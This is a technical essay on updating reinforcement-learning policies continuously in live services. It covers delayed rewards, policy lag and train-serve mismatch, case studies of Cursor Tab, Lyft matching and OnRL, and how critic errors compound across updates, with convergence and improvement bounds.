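The time limit affects what the policy learns. Suppose programmers would accept 30% of suggestions in some state, but one in five of those acceptances comes after the limit, because the suggestion is long and takes time to read. The logged acceptance rate is then 24%. With the running example's rewards, the expected reward of showing the suggestion falls from +0.05 to −0.01, and the learner stops showing suggestions that are worth showing. More data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

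A longer limit reduces this error but delays the update. It also makes the handling of pending decisions more important. Some acceptances arrive within a second, whereas a rejection by timeout always takes the full limit. If the trainer closes a batch early and keeps only the completed records, the batch overrepresents acceptances. This hardly matters when a batch covers two hours, but it could matter a great deal when updates are seconds apart.

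Some rewards never arrive because the editor crashes or loses its connection. The operator can then drop the record or count it as a rejection, and both choices can introduce bias. Dropping records is harmless only if the failures are unrelated to the action. If long suggestions make the editor crash, dropping those records removes the suggestions' worst outcomes from the training data.

An operator can also replace the missing reactions with predictions. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising system that serves more than 400 million people a day at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. At intervals, the system samples candidates from the current policy, and a reward model estimates their engagement and commercial value, so the learner gets scores for candidates that users never saw. However, the reward model learns from the same stream of user data as the policy, so a fault in that data can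 affect both the policy and the model that scores its output.

### Stale data and mixed versions

Sona's pipeline sends a new model to the servers every 10 minutes. A user's action takes longer to affect the model in service, 45 minutes at the median and 60 at the 99th percentile, because the pipeline first has to group actions into sessions, build samples and train on them. About four newer versions therefore start serving before a typical action affects the model in service. Sona trains its model to predict users' next actions and does not use reinforcement learning, so the delay mainly makes the model less current. In an actor-critic learner, the same delay would cause *policy lag*, meaning that the policy being updated is no longer the one that produced the data.

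A batch can also contain data from several versions of the policy, because operators often roll out a new model gradually. Suppose version A shows the comment suggestion with probability 0.10 and version B shows it with probability 0.40. If the trainer wrongly treats all the rows as B's, it gives A's comment suggestions a weight of 1 instead of 4. For a row with a positive advantage, the correct weight would have led PPO's clip to remove the row's influence on the actor, but the mistake makes the learner push the probability up further.

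Sessions that span a deployment are harder to handle. If version A makes the first half of the decisions and version B the second half, A's decisions get credit for rewards that resulted from B's. Correcting this requires weights for the later decisions too, and multiplying many weights together gives very noisy estimates. Operators can discard the old rows instead, but replacing them exposes more users to the policy.

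Testing several candidates at once adds to the mixture of policies behind the training data. Sona runs several learners on one stream of events. One learner updates the deployed model, and the others update variants under evaluation. If those variants were reinforcement learners, they would train mostly on decisions made by the deployed policy, so their data would be off-policy from the start, however quickly it arrived.

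### When training and serving software disagree

A language-model service often uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. RLinf, for instance, separates the serving backend from the trainer and sends updated weights between them. The two programs may add numbers in a different order, use different number formats or approximate the same operation differently, so they can give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights.

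The differences can add up over a long answer. If the trainer's probability is 0.1% too high for each of 500 tokens, its probability for the whole answer is 65% too high ($1.001^{500} \approx 1.65$). If the errors are instead independent and equally likely in either direction, they mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 2%. PPO usually applies its clip to each token, so a small mismatch does less damage than in a method that weights the whole answer. But the mismatch still makes the data slightly off-policy before the first gradient step.

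Number formats are one likely source of mismatch. RLinf trained in bf16 rather than fp16, both 16-bit formats, because gradients were steadier early in training. Bf16 keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so a server that uses a different format will round differently. Neither RLinf nor Jain reports how large the mismatch was. Before any update, an operator can measure it by logging the server's probabilities and comparing them with the trainer's for the same model version.

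### Putting the new version into service

Deploying a new policy can slow responses for users even if the policy is good. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes a recommendation server that handles up to 60,000 requests a second. Its engineers originally rebuilt the serving software for each update and pushed it straight to the machines answering requests. During updates, the slowest 1% of responses took two to three times as long as usual. The current design prepares and validates the new version away from live traffic, then switches requests to it in one step, which removed the visible spikes in response time.

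In a reinforcement learner, such delays would also contaminate the reward. Programmers reject a code suggestion that arrives after they have typed the line, however good it is, and the rejection lowers the suggestion's reward. If every deployment slows the service, each new version starts with a run of rejections caused by the delay. Checking that the software runs properly prevents this, but a policy that makes worse decisions could pass the same check.

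### Cursor Tab

In September 2025, Jain reported that Cursor's suggestion model, Tab, handled over 400 million requests a day. If requests arrive evenly, each 1.5- to 2-hour update cycle covers 25 to 33 million of them.

Cursor's engineers trained the Tab model to avoid producing bad suggestions, rather than filtering its output, because they wanted to use what the model had already learned about the code. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a filter, according to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites. A small statistical model scored each suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%.

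The running example's reward scheme builds a similar threshold into the training. For any threshold $\tau$, an operator can give a reward of $1-\tau$ for an acceptance and $-\tau$ for a rejection. The expected reward of showing a suggestion is then

$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau,$$

which is positive exactly when the chance of acceptance exceeds $\tau$. Cursor's example uses $\tau = 0.25$. To reproduce Copilot's 15% cutoff, the rewards would be 0.85 and −0.15.

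The published formula for the update is a one-step policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

The formula has no critic, no estimate of later reward and no baseline. Under the illustrative reward, a sample in which the policy shows nothing has a reward of 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient, so all learning comes from suggestions that programmers see. Jain doesn't say whether the production system adds clipping or other corrections to this formula.

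The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

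These are the company's own figures. Jain doesn't describe how Cursor compared the two models, so it's unclear how much of the change came from live learning. The accept rate also measures only whether programmers accepted a suggestion when it appeared, not whether they kept the code. Behdin and colleagues cite the same figures to argue for continual learning, but they took them from Cursor's post, so this isn't independent confirmation.

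RLinf tried to reproduce the method but had too few real users, so it used a language model to score the completions. Training raised a small model's average score on 1,000 test cases from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than that of a model about twenty times its size. But training on a language model's scores can teach a model that scorer's preferences, which may differ from what programmers want. The experiment shows that the training software works, but offers little further evidence about how the loop behaves with live feedback.

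### Lyft's matching system

Lyft assigns drivers to riders using a system with a critic that learns from live data, but no separate actor. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), who describe the system in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, began the project early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand and the supply of drivers changed in ways they couldn't predict from older data. Earlier ride-hailing systems learned a value function from historical data and then left it unchanged for, say, a week. Lyft's system updates its estimates continuously.

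The critic estimates how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. For example, suppose two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am, and one goes on to earn \$300 while the other stops early with \$150. The value of that state is the average, \$225. To judge a possible trip, the system computes its advantage:

$$\Delta(s,a) = r + (1-p)\big(\gamma^d V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

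Here $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ is the chance of a cancellation, $d$ is the length of the trip and $s'$ is the driver's state at the destination. A cancelled trip leaves the driver where they were, so the change in value counts only if the trip goes ahead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver in Oakland can take either of two trips, each with a 10% chance of cancellation. The first has an expected fare of \$40 but ends in a quiet suburb, where the discounted value is \$205, compared with a value of \$225 at the driver's current location. Its advantage is $40 + 0.9 \times (205 - 225) = 22$. The second has an expected fare of \$25 but ends in a busy area worth \$228, so its advantage is 27.7, which makes it the better trip for this driver despite the lower fare.

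The driver may not get that trip, because other drivers compete for the same riders. Every few seconds, Lyft matches waiting riders with available drivers by solving an optimization problem. It uses the advantages as weights $w_{i,j}$ and chooses the matches with the highest total weight, allowing at most one rider per driver and one driver per rider. If a second driver had advantages of 5 for the first trip and 26 for the second, Lyft would send the first driver to the suburb, because that arrangement totals $22 + 26 = 48$ and the other totals $27.7 + 5 = 32.7$.

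The optimizer takes the actor's place. It has no learned parameters, so the policy changes whenever the values do. After each round of matching, the system adjusts the values with a TD update:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma^{d} V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The update treats the rider's destination as the driver's next state. If a driver stays idle, the reward is zero and the update treats the wait as a four-second trip, which slightly lowers the value of the area. When many drivers are idle in one place, these small reductions add up and the optimizer has less reason to send more drivers there.

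This design avoids some of the faults described above. The matching rule picks the highest total, so there are no action probabilities to lose and no importance weights to compute. But the design also has no equivalent of PPO's clip, so a large error in the values can change which drivers go where in the next round of matching, a few seconds later.

Lyft could have used a neural network as the critic, as other researchers had. Azagirre and colleagues accept that deep networks suit such a complex state space, but they judged them not transparent enough for a critical component that learns in real time. They chose a linear function instead:

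$$V(s) \approx \sum_k w_s(k)\, v(k)$$

Each factor $k$ stands for a feature such as a square on the map, a time of day, a type of vehicle or a combination of these. The system learns the factor values $v(k)$, while the weights $w_s(k)$ are fixed in advance. For map squares, the weight falls as the driver's distance from the centre of the square increases. Sharing factors also helps with sparse data, because a trip from one street updates the estimate for nearby streets where no one has requested a ride.

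The linear form makes the source of a bad match much easier to find, because an engineer can break the value of a location into its factors and see which one is wrong. In a deep network, one update can change estimates across the whole city through weights that have no individual meaning. Lyft's engineers could also draw the values on a map and check them against common sense. In San Francisco, high values covered only the downtown area at night but spread across the Bay Area on a busy weekday morning. In Miami, values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand increased and drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels several days later.

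Although the critic was readable, Azagirre and colleagues say that their first version ignored some details of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a nontrivial number of cases. The formulas simplify real trips, in which Lyft may reassign a driver who is already on the way to a rider, or match a driver who hasn't yet dropped off the previous rider. The learner also reacts to changes that other teams at Lyft make, so launching it required those teams' agreement.

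Lyft released the system in all its markets in late 2021, after a month-long switchback experiment that turned the algorithm on and off. The company estimates that the system brings in more than \$30 million a year in extra revenue. The experiment tested the learning system as a whole but couldn't test each later update, since the values now change with every round of matching.

### OnRL: PPO in live video calls

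OnRL used PPO in the live video service of the shopping app Taobao. About every 50 milliseconds, a small neural network receives measurements of packet loss, delay and throughput, and picks one of 25 bitrates from 0.1 to 2.5 megabits per second. A second small network acts as the critic. The reward rises with throughput and falls with loss, delay and sudden changes in quality. The learner updates in the background after every 32 decisions, or about every 1.6 seconds, with PPO's clip width set to 0.2.

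Each user has a separate learner that adapts during the call. Once a day, usually in the early morning, a server averages the networks' weights across users. New users start with the plain average, and existing users get an average that counts their own model more heavily. Users therefore run different model versions by design, but each learner trains on its own user's data, so the versions don't mix within a batch.

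Zhang and colleagues describe no test of an update before it controls a call. They rely on a fallback policy, a conventional rule called Google Congestion Control (GCC). A detector monitors delays and switches control to GCC when they pass a threshold that adapts to the network. Whenever this happens, a penalty lowers the learner's reward, which discourages it from triggering the fallback. On a one-hour test trace, the fallback reduced the stall rate from 2.30% to 0.99%, with GCC taking over 17 times for a total of 28 seconds. Because the detector can act only after delays begin to rise, the fallback mostly shortens bad episodes rather than preventing them.

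The live trial lasted a month and covered 151 users and 543 hours of video:

| Connection | Stall rate, standard rule | Stall rate, OnRL |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 2.04% | 1.75% |
| Changing networks | 8.23% | 2.27% |
| Stable networks | 0.14% | 1.13% |

Overall, stalls fell by 14% with almost the same video throughput. But on stable networks, which made up 63% of the sample, the stall rate was eight times as high as before. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the learner kept exploring for bandwidth that wasn't there. If they are right, much of the harm from exploration fell on users whose connections had worked well.

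The overall figure warrants caution because every session ran the standard rule for the first 10 minutes and OnRL afterwards, so the comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changes as a call goes on. The subgroup figures also don't match the total. Weighting the standard rule's stall rates by the subgroups' reported shares gives about 3.1%, not 2.04%. The results also come from the system's own designers. The difference between changing and stable networks is more convincing than the average because it is large.

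Zhang and colleagues also tested a PPO policy without live learning. Its stall rate rose by 51% when they moved it from the simulator where it was trained to a physical test network, although both replayed the same three-hour trace. In live use, OnRL had fewer stalls than policies trained in a simulator or on the test network, but that comparison covered only one user and 10 hours of video.

### Few documented cases

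OnRL still looks unusual. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation for Quality of Experience Optimization in Real-Time Video Communication* (2025) calls online exploration unsafe in production and describes OnRL as "a notable exception" to the practice of training in simulators. Rawat's survey, which leaves out games, robotics and language-model training, finds that field applications are rare and seldom well documented. It is hard to find clear public accounts from 2025 and 2026 of live systems that update both an actor and a learned critic. Companies may run such systems without publishing, so the lack of accounts is only weak evidence that they are rare.

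The closest other case in Rawat's survey is an older system at Taobao that helps new products get noticed. Its actor gives each product a score, and its critic estimates the product's future value. The system learns from daily summaries, however, not individual requests. A conventional ranking model also limits how much the score can change what shoppers see. In a one-week A/B test in 2021, new products' page views rose by 8.67% and their sales by 18.03%.

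| System | Algorithm | Update interval | Check before an update acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | One-step policy gradient, no critic | 1.5–2 hours | None described | Company figures, comparison not described |
| Lyft matching | Linear critic and matching optimizer | Every few seconds | None per update; experiment before launch | Company's own experiment |
| OnRL | PPO with a critic | Seconds, plus daily averaging | None described; fallback policy | Designers' own trial |
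| Taobao new products | Actor-critic | Learns from daily data | None reported for each update; limited influence on ranking | Developers' own A/B test |
| Horizon notifications | Deep Q-network, no separate actor | Daily | Off-policy evaluation, then partial release | Company's own A/B test |
| RLinf reproduction | PPO without a critic | Immediate | None for test users; A/B test before wider release | Developers' own test with a language-model judge |

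Some recent designs update more slowly so that every cycle can include a live test. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes running each new policy in an A/B test that measures its results and also collects the data for the next value function. This keeps the data on-policy, but if the policy almost always picks the same action, the test provides little data about the alternatives. Collecting data with a more exploratory policy solves this problem but makes off-policy corrections necessary again.

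A live test also takes time. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a marketing system at Taobao whose A/B tests last two weeks, with 5% of traffic in each group. An operator who tested every policy this way, one at a time, could release at most 26 a year, whereas Cursor's cycle allows 12 to 16 a day. MARS retrains its policy every week. If retraining continues during a test, the result covers at least two policies, and the version in service when the test ends has been live for at most a week.

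## How errors compound across updates

Cursor can release a dozen versions of its suggestion model in a day, and Lyft's value estimates change every few seconds. Many updates can therefore follow a mistake before anyone notices it. Some mistakes disappear because the next batch of data contradicts them, but others last or get worse because they change what the next batch contains.

### From a critic error to missing data

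Suppose the critic underestimates the rewards that follow a suggestion in some state. The estimated advantage of showing a suggestion there is then too low, so the actor shows fewer, and the next batch contains less evidence for correcting the estimate. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) analyses both how critic error biases the actor's update and how changes in the actor move the critic's training target.

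An idealised example shows how quickly the amount of evidence can fall. The policy starts by showing suggestions with probability 0.30, and the underestimate makes each update cut that probability by 20%, which is within PPO's usual clip range. After ten updates, the probability is $0.30 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 0.032$. The last column of the table gives the standard error (the typical size of an estimate's random error) for a true acceptance rate of 40%.

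| Updates | Probability of showing | Trials per 1,000 decisions | Standard error of the acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 300 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 0.098 | 98 | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 0.032 | 32 | 8.6 points |
| 20 | 0.003 | 3 | 26 points |

Over the first ten updates, the number of trials falls to about a ninth. The standard error roughly triples, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. The service now needs about 9,300 decisions to collect the 300 trials it used to get from 1,000.

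The example assumes that the underestimate lasts through all ten updates. A critic that learned only from immediate reactions would probably correct it after the first batch, which still has 300 trials. The underestimate can last longer if it concerns rewards that arrive much later, if the critic is a network that shares weights across many states, or if the batches are small.

Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, traced a case of this loop in a simulation called Four Rooms, where PPO had to learn to cross a small grid from the top-left room to the bottom-right one. At about round 50, the critic overestimated the value of squares along the left wall. By round 60, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom room. The critic then had little data from that room, so its estimates there got worse, and performance collapsed at about round 80. Performance later recovered,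 but only because the policy stayed away from the problem area, and PPO never learned the good route through it. This happened even though PPO used fresh data from its current policy throughout.

Sandhu and Parr use Four Rooms, a single small task, to argue for an alternative. Their algorithm keeps the policy under evaluation fixed while a separate behaviour policy gathers data, and replaces the fixed policy once the critic's estimates settle. It found the best route in Four Rooms. On 16 Atari games, it scored significantly higher than PPO on six and significantly lower on none. On simulated robots, it was about level with PPO, so hasty updates seem to matter in some tasks and not in others. The method wouldn't necessarily protect users of a live service, because they would encounter the behaviour policy, which still changes every round.

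Even without critic error, a policy can almost stop visiting states it still needs to learn about. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an example with two states and exact gradients. The policy initially spends 80% of its time in the first state and 20% in the second. As it improves its choices in the first state, it stays there more, and it visits the second state as rarely as one step in ten million. The average reward then barely changes for a very long time, because further progress depends on learning in the second state. At that rate, a learner that had to estimate the gradient from experience would wait about ten million steps for each useful observation.

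### Small updates can add up

PPO's clip applies to each batch separately, so ten increases of 20% can raise an action's probability from 0.10 to $0.10 \times 1.2^{10} \approx 0.62$. TRPO's limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent this compounding either. In a state with two actions, ten updates that each reach a KL divergence of 0.01 can raise an action's probability from 0.10 to about 0.74.

A learner that starts from a poor policy needs large total changes to improve, and a strict limit on total drift would prevent them. Drift is harmful when a series of updates keeps moving the policy in the same wrong direction. Random errors in the advantage estimates mostly cancel. If each update raised or lowered an action's probability by 20% at random, the probability would typically change by a factor of about two after ten updates. A critic error that lasts for all ten updates pushes the probability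 the same way each time and changes it by a factor of about six.

An operator can detect this kind of drift by comparing the current policy with a fixed checkpoint as well as with the previous version. In the example above, the KL divergence is 0.59 for the whole move from 0.10 to 0.62, compared with 0.002 for the first increase.

### Overestimated actions

Even when the critic's errors are random and average out to zero, they bias the actor's updates. The actor moves towards the actions with the highest estimates, and the critic is more likely to have overestimated those.

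Suppose three lengths of suggestion all have a true value of 0.15. The critic has 32 trials of each, so each estimate has a standard error of about 0.086. Each estimate is right on average, but if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the three is too high by about 0.073 on average. With 300 trials of each, the average excess would be about 0.024. The two problems reinforce each other because an action with fewer trials has a noisier estimate.

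Bootstrapping spreads overestimates to other states. In Q-learning, which has no separate actor, the critic's target includes the highest estimate for the next state. If taking the highest estimate adds an error of 0.073 at every later decision, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the critic's values end up about $0.9 \times 0.073 / (1 - 0.9) \approx 0.66$ too high.

An actor-critic learner doesn't explicitly take the maximum over estimated action values, so it wasn't obvious that it would also overestimate them. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that it does for deterministic policies, provided that the updates are small and some other conditions hold. They also measured the effect in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the predecessor of TD3, on two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping. The critic's average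 estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the actual average return from 1,000 episodes.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of noise in the critic from the effect of its interaction with the actor. Off-policy critics usually compute their targets with a *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed this delay and kept the policy fixed, the estimates became more volatile but still converged. When the policy was also learning from those estimates, they diverged, because the policy kept moving towards the critic's errors.

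To address this problem, TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates, delays actor updates and changes its target networks slowly. Removing the two-critic minimum cut the average return from 4,185 to 850 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 3,305 to 1,837 on the hopping robot, but slightly raised it on a third robot. The harm from overestimation therefore depends heavily on the task.

Taking the lower estimate can cause underestimation instead. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this much less harmful, because the policy avoids underestimated actions and the error doesn't spread through its updates. But in a live system, a policy that avoids an action stops gathering evidence about it, as in the first example. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats TD3's underestimation as a problem in itself. *DVPO* (2025) reports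 a related problem in language-model training. When a PPO critic uses the lowest of several estimates, training becomes stable, but the estimated values collapse towards their lower bound.

PPO is less exposed to overestimation than DDPG because its critic's targets come from what the policy did, not from the action with the highest estimate. Four Rooms shows that overestimation can still occur.

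### When the critic diverges

A critic's errors can also grow without limit while the policy stays the same. This can happen when a learner combines function approximation (where states share parameters), bootstrapping, and off-policy data, which researchers call the *deadly triad*.

Course slides by Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, include a standard example. Two states have estimated values $w$ and $2w$, so one number controls both, and the first state leads to the second with no reward. The slides start from $w = 10$, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. The TD error in the first state is $0.99 \times 20 - 10 = 9.8$, so the update raises $w$ to $10 + 0.1 \times 9.8 = 10.98$. In general,

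$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99 \times 2w - w) = 1.098\,w.$$

Each update moves the first state's estimate toward its target. But the target depends on the second state's estimate, which rises twice as fast, so the gap between them widens. After 50 updates on this transition alone, $w$ is above 1,000. If there are no rewards anywhere, the correct answer is $w = 0$, which the critic could represent exactly.

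Whether the value estimates diverge depends on how often the learner updates each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses a two-state example in which the first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and there is no reward. With values $w$ and $2w$, the TD error in the second state is $0.99 \times 2w - 2w = -0.02w$, and an update there multiplies $w$ by 0.996. A learner that follows the policy passes through the first state once and then stays in the second. After 24 updates there, the growth from the first state has been cancelled, and $w$ continues to shrink towards zero. On-policy data prevents divergence in this example because the learner can't collect the transition that inflates $w$ without also collecting the ones that reduce it. If a replay buffer supplied the two states equally often, $w$ would grow by about 9% with each pair of updates.

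The protection depends on the whole mix of states, even when the current policy made every decision. Suppose an operator saves storage by keeping only the first 11 decisions of each session. The batch then has one update that raises $w$ for every ten that lower it, but $w$ still grows by about 5.5% per session.

The general result behind the example is that a basic TD method with a linear critic converges when trained on on-policy data, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. Lyft's matching system comes fairly close to these conditions because its critic is linear and learns from the system's own matches, but its policy changes after every round. The guarantee does not cover neural networks. *Learning to Play* (2026) recommends on-policy data for better convergence but also cites an example where on-policy training diverged.

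SAC and TD3 combine all three parts of the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data. PPO is closer to on-policy learning, but repeated passes over a batch, late rewards and mixed model versions all make its data somewhat off-policy. In practice, value estimates seem to grow without limit only rarely. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) describes deep reinforcement learning as more prone to "soft" divergence, in which estimates become unrealistic but stay finite.

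An error that stays finite can still last a long time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) explains that an off-policy learner may rarely update the estimates it uses as targets. A state with plenty of data can therefore keep a wrong value if that value depends on a later state with almost none. In the code editor, the log might contain thousands of suggestions in comments but very few of the situations that follow an accepted suggestion.

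### How much performance critic errors can cost

*Approximate policy iteration* is a simple model of the actor-critic cycle that allows a worst-case calculation. The learner estimates the current policy's values, switches in every state to the action with the highest estimate, and repeats. Kakade and Langford cite the standard result that if the critic's error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, one update can lower a state's value by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

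Over many updates, two effects work against each other. Each update shrinks the worst gap between the current policy and the best one by a factor of $\gamma$, but critic error can add up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ back. Adding up these contributions gives a long-run loss of at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

*Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* (2024) derives a close variant for errors in action values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bounds are:

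| Discount factor | Highest possible return | Most that one update can lose | Most that the policy can lose in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 198 |

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the critic's error $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.01 in every state, and each update makes the policy greedy with respect to the critic. The standard bound on the long-run loss in expected return from any state is then $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss could be as much as 1.8, or 18% of the highest possible return of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 198, but the highest possible return is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. For the bound to limit the loss to 10 out of 100, the critic's error would have to stay below about 0.0005 in every state.

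The bound doesn't grow with the number of updates. If the critic's errors stay small, old mistakes lose their influence. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) proves a related bound that multiplies each error by $\gamma$ for every update since it occurred. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error from ten updates ago counts about 35% as much as a new one.

However, $\varepsilon$ is the critic's largest error across all states, including those the policy no longer visits. The error in those states can grow from one update to the next, so an operator can't assume that $\varepsilon$ is fixed. The bound is also a worst case, and most learners will do much better.

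Sandhu and Parr derive a bound for a single update that depends on average errors instead:

$$V^{\text{new}} - V^{\text{old}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\hat{A}_{\text{new}} - \varepsilon_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Here $\hat{A}_{\text{new}}$ is the new policy's average advantage according to the critic, and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}$ is the critic's average error. Both averages are over the states the *new* policy will reach and the actions it will take there. A critic could be perfectly accurate on all the data so far and still lead to a harmful update, if the new policy reaches situations the old one rarely did. An operator who updates in place gets data on those situations only once the new policy is serving users.

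### When small steps guarantee improvement

Kakade and Langford found conditions under which updates do reliably improve a policy. Their method, *conservative policy iteration*, doesn't switch fully to the candidate policy $\pi'$ that the critic recommends. It mixes a small share $\alpha$ of the candidate into the current policy:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'$$

Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the *current* policy visits, which the learner can estimate before the update. Let $M$ be the size of the candidate's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. Then the gain in performance is at least

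$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The first term is the gain if the mix of states stays the same. The second is a penalty for the change in that mix, and it becomes negligible as $\alpha$ approaches zero. So if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, a small enough step always helps, even if the candidate makes some states worse.

The step $\alpha$ has to be very small. Kakade and Langford scale values to lie between 0 and the maximum reward $R$, and recommend $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/(4R)$. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, the new policy follows the candidate on 0.25% of decisions, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. If $M = 1$, no gain is guaranteed once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.6%.

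Small steps guarantee improvement only if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive. The full algorithm therefore estimates $\mathbb{A}$ from new data before each update and stops if the estimate is too low. With high probability, every update it makes is an improvement. Operators who update in place skip this evaluation, so they don't have that guarantee.

The evaluation would be hard to run on a live service. To estimate $\mathbb{A}$, the algorithm takes uniformly random actions at sampled moments and records what follows, so some users would receive random decisions. It also needs to start from states drawn from a chosen distribution, which Kakade and Langford acknowledge is a much stronger requirement than learning from a single, irreversible stream of experience. New user sessions can supply states from the service's usual starting distribution, which is enough for the improvement guarantee. But the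 final policy may be far from the best one if it rarely reaches the states that a better policy would visit.

PPO and TRPO use the idea of small steps but don't guarantee that each update improves the policy. Sandhu and Parr calculate that at $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteed improvement would require the policy to change by less than a quarter of a percent in every state. Engstrom and colleagues measured average KL divergences of about 0.05 for PPO and TRPO updates, which Sandhu and Parr estimate is at least 20 times too large for a guarantee. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) develops step-size rules for learners with function approximation that reduce the step as the candidate policy differs more from the current one.

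### Does fresh data correct the errors?

Live learners keep collecting data from their current policy, so users' reactions often soon expose a wrong estimate, particularly an overestimate. If the critic overrates a type of suggestion, the actor shows it more often, and users' rejections bring the estimate down. Underestimates are harder to correct because the actor takes underrated actions less often and so collects less data about them.

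Continued exploration can fix this if there is enough traffic. Suppose the code editor shows suggestions at least 5% of the time in every state. A thousand decisions in one state then include at least 50 trials. If the true acceptance rate is 40%, the standard error is about 7 points, so an estimate that is 20 points too low would be detectable. A service the size of Cursor Tab handles at least 25 million requests per update cycle, and exploring on just 0.1% of them would give 25,000 trials. OnRL, the video-call system, chooses among 25 bitrates but makes only 32 decisions per update, so even a uniformly random policy would try each bitrate only about once.

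Exploration also has to reach the right states. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random takes about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, the data are fresh but contain no information about the goal.

The reward must also arrive quickly compared with the updates. If a reaction takes four update cycles to reach the learner, the probability in the opening example falls from 0.30 to 0.12 before the first correction is possible. The actions must be reversible too, because a programmer who turns suggestions off stops supplying data, as does a machine that the policy has damaged.

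If these conditions hold, a one-step learner with many users should correct most of its errors. Cursor's and Lyft's reports of improvement fit this only in part, because Lyft's critic must also forecast hours ahead. In problems with more steps, the critic can keep misjudging actions despite plenty of fresh data, as several 2026 experiments with PPO and related methods show.

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests PPO in a simulated trading game with a known mathematical solution, so neither a faulty reward nor an unclear goal can explain a bad result. PPO still performed weakly in one setting after four million training transitions. The researchers compared the critic's ranking of pairs of similar actions with the ranking from complete simulated returns. The critic often ranked these pairs incorrectly, which they consider a plausible but unproven cause of the weak performance.

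*Zero Collapse* (2026) examines a bidding problem in which the reward changes abruptly at a threshold. Near a collapse, the true value of a bid rose from about 10 just below the threshold to about 15 just above it, but the critic's estimates fell. An actor that follows such a critic moves towards bids that earn nothing. This evidence comes from a single diagnostic run of an actor-critic learner, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

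In language-model training, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that the training reward collapsed under PPO's standard objective. Switching the actor's objective to DPPO made training stable when $\lambda = 1$, so the critic wasn't the only source of instability. Training became unstable again when $\lambda$ was set to 0.99, which includes the critic's predictions in the advantages. The rewards were all 0 or 1, but the critic sometimes predicted values outside that range. Restricting its predictions to that range made training stable again.

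An operator of a live system could apply the same restriction with very little effort wherever the range of possible returns is known. The ranking test from the trading game is harder to reproduce. A simulator can replay the same situation with each of two actions and follow both to the end, but in a live system a programmer sees only one of the two actions, and a complete return takes a whole session to observe.

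## Long-running training and the cost of freezing a policy

Freezing a policy stops errors from building up across updates, but the policy may then perform worse as conditions change. Behdin and colleagues consider this decline serious enough that many deployed systems should never stop learning. However, a neural network that trains for long enough can lose what it has learned, and even its ability to learn.

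### The case for continued updating

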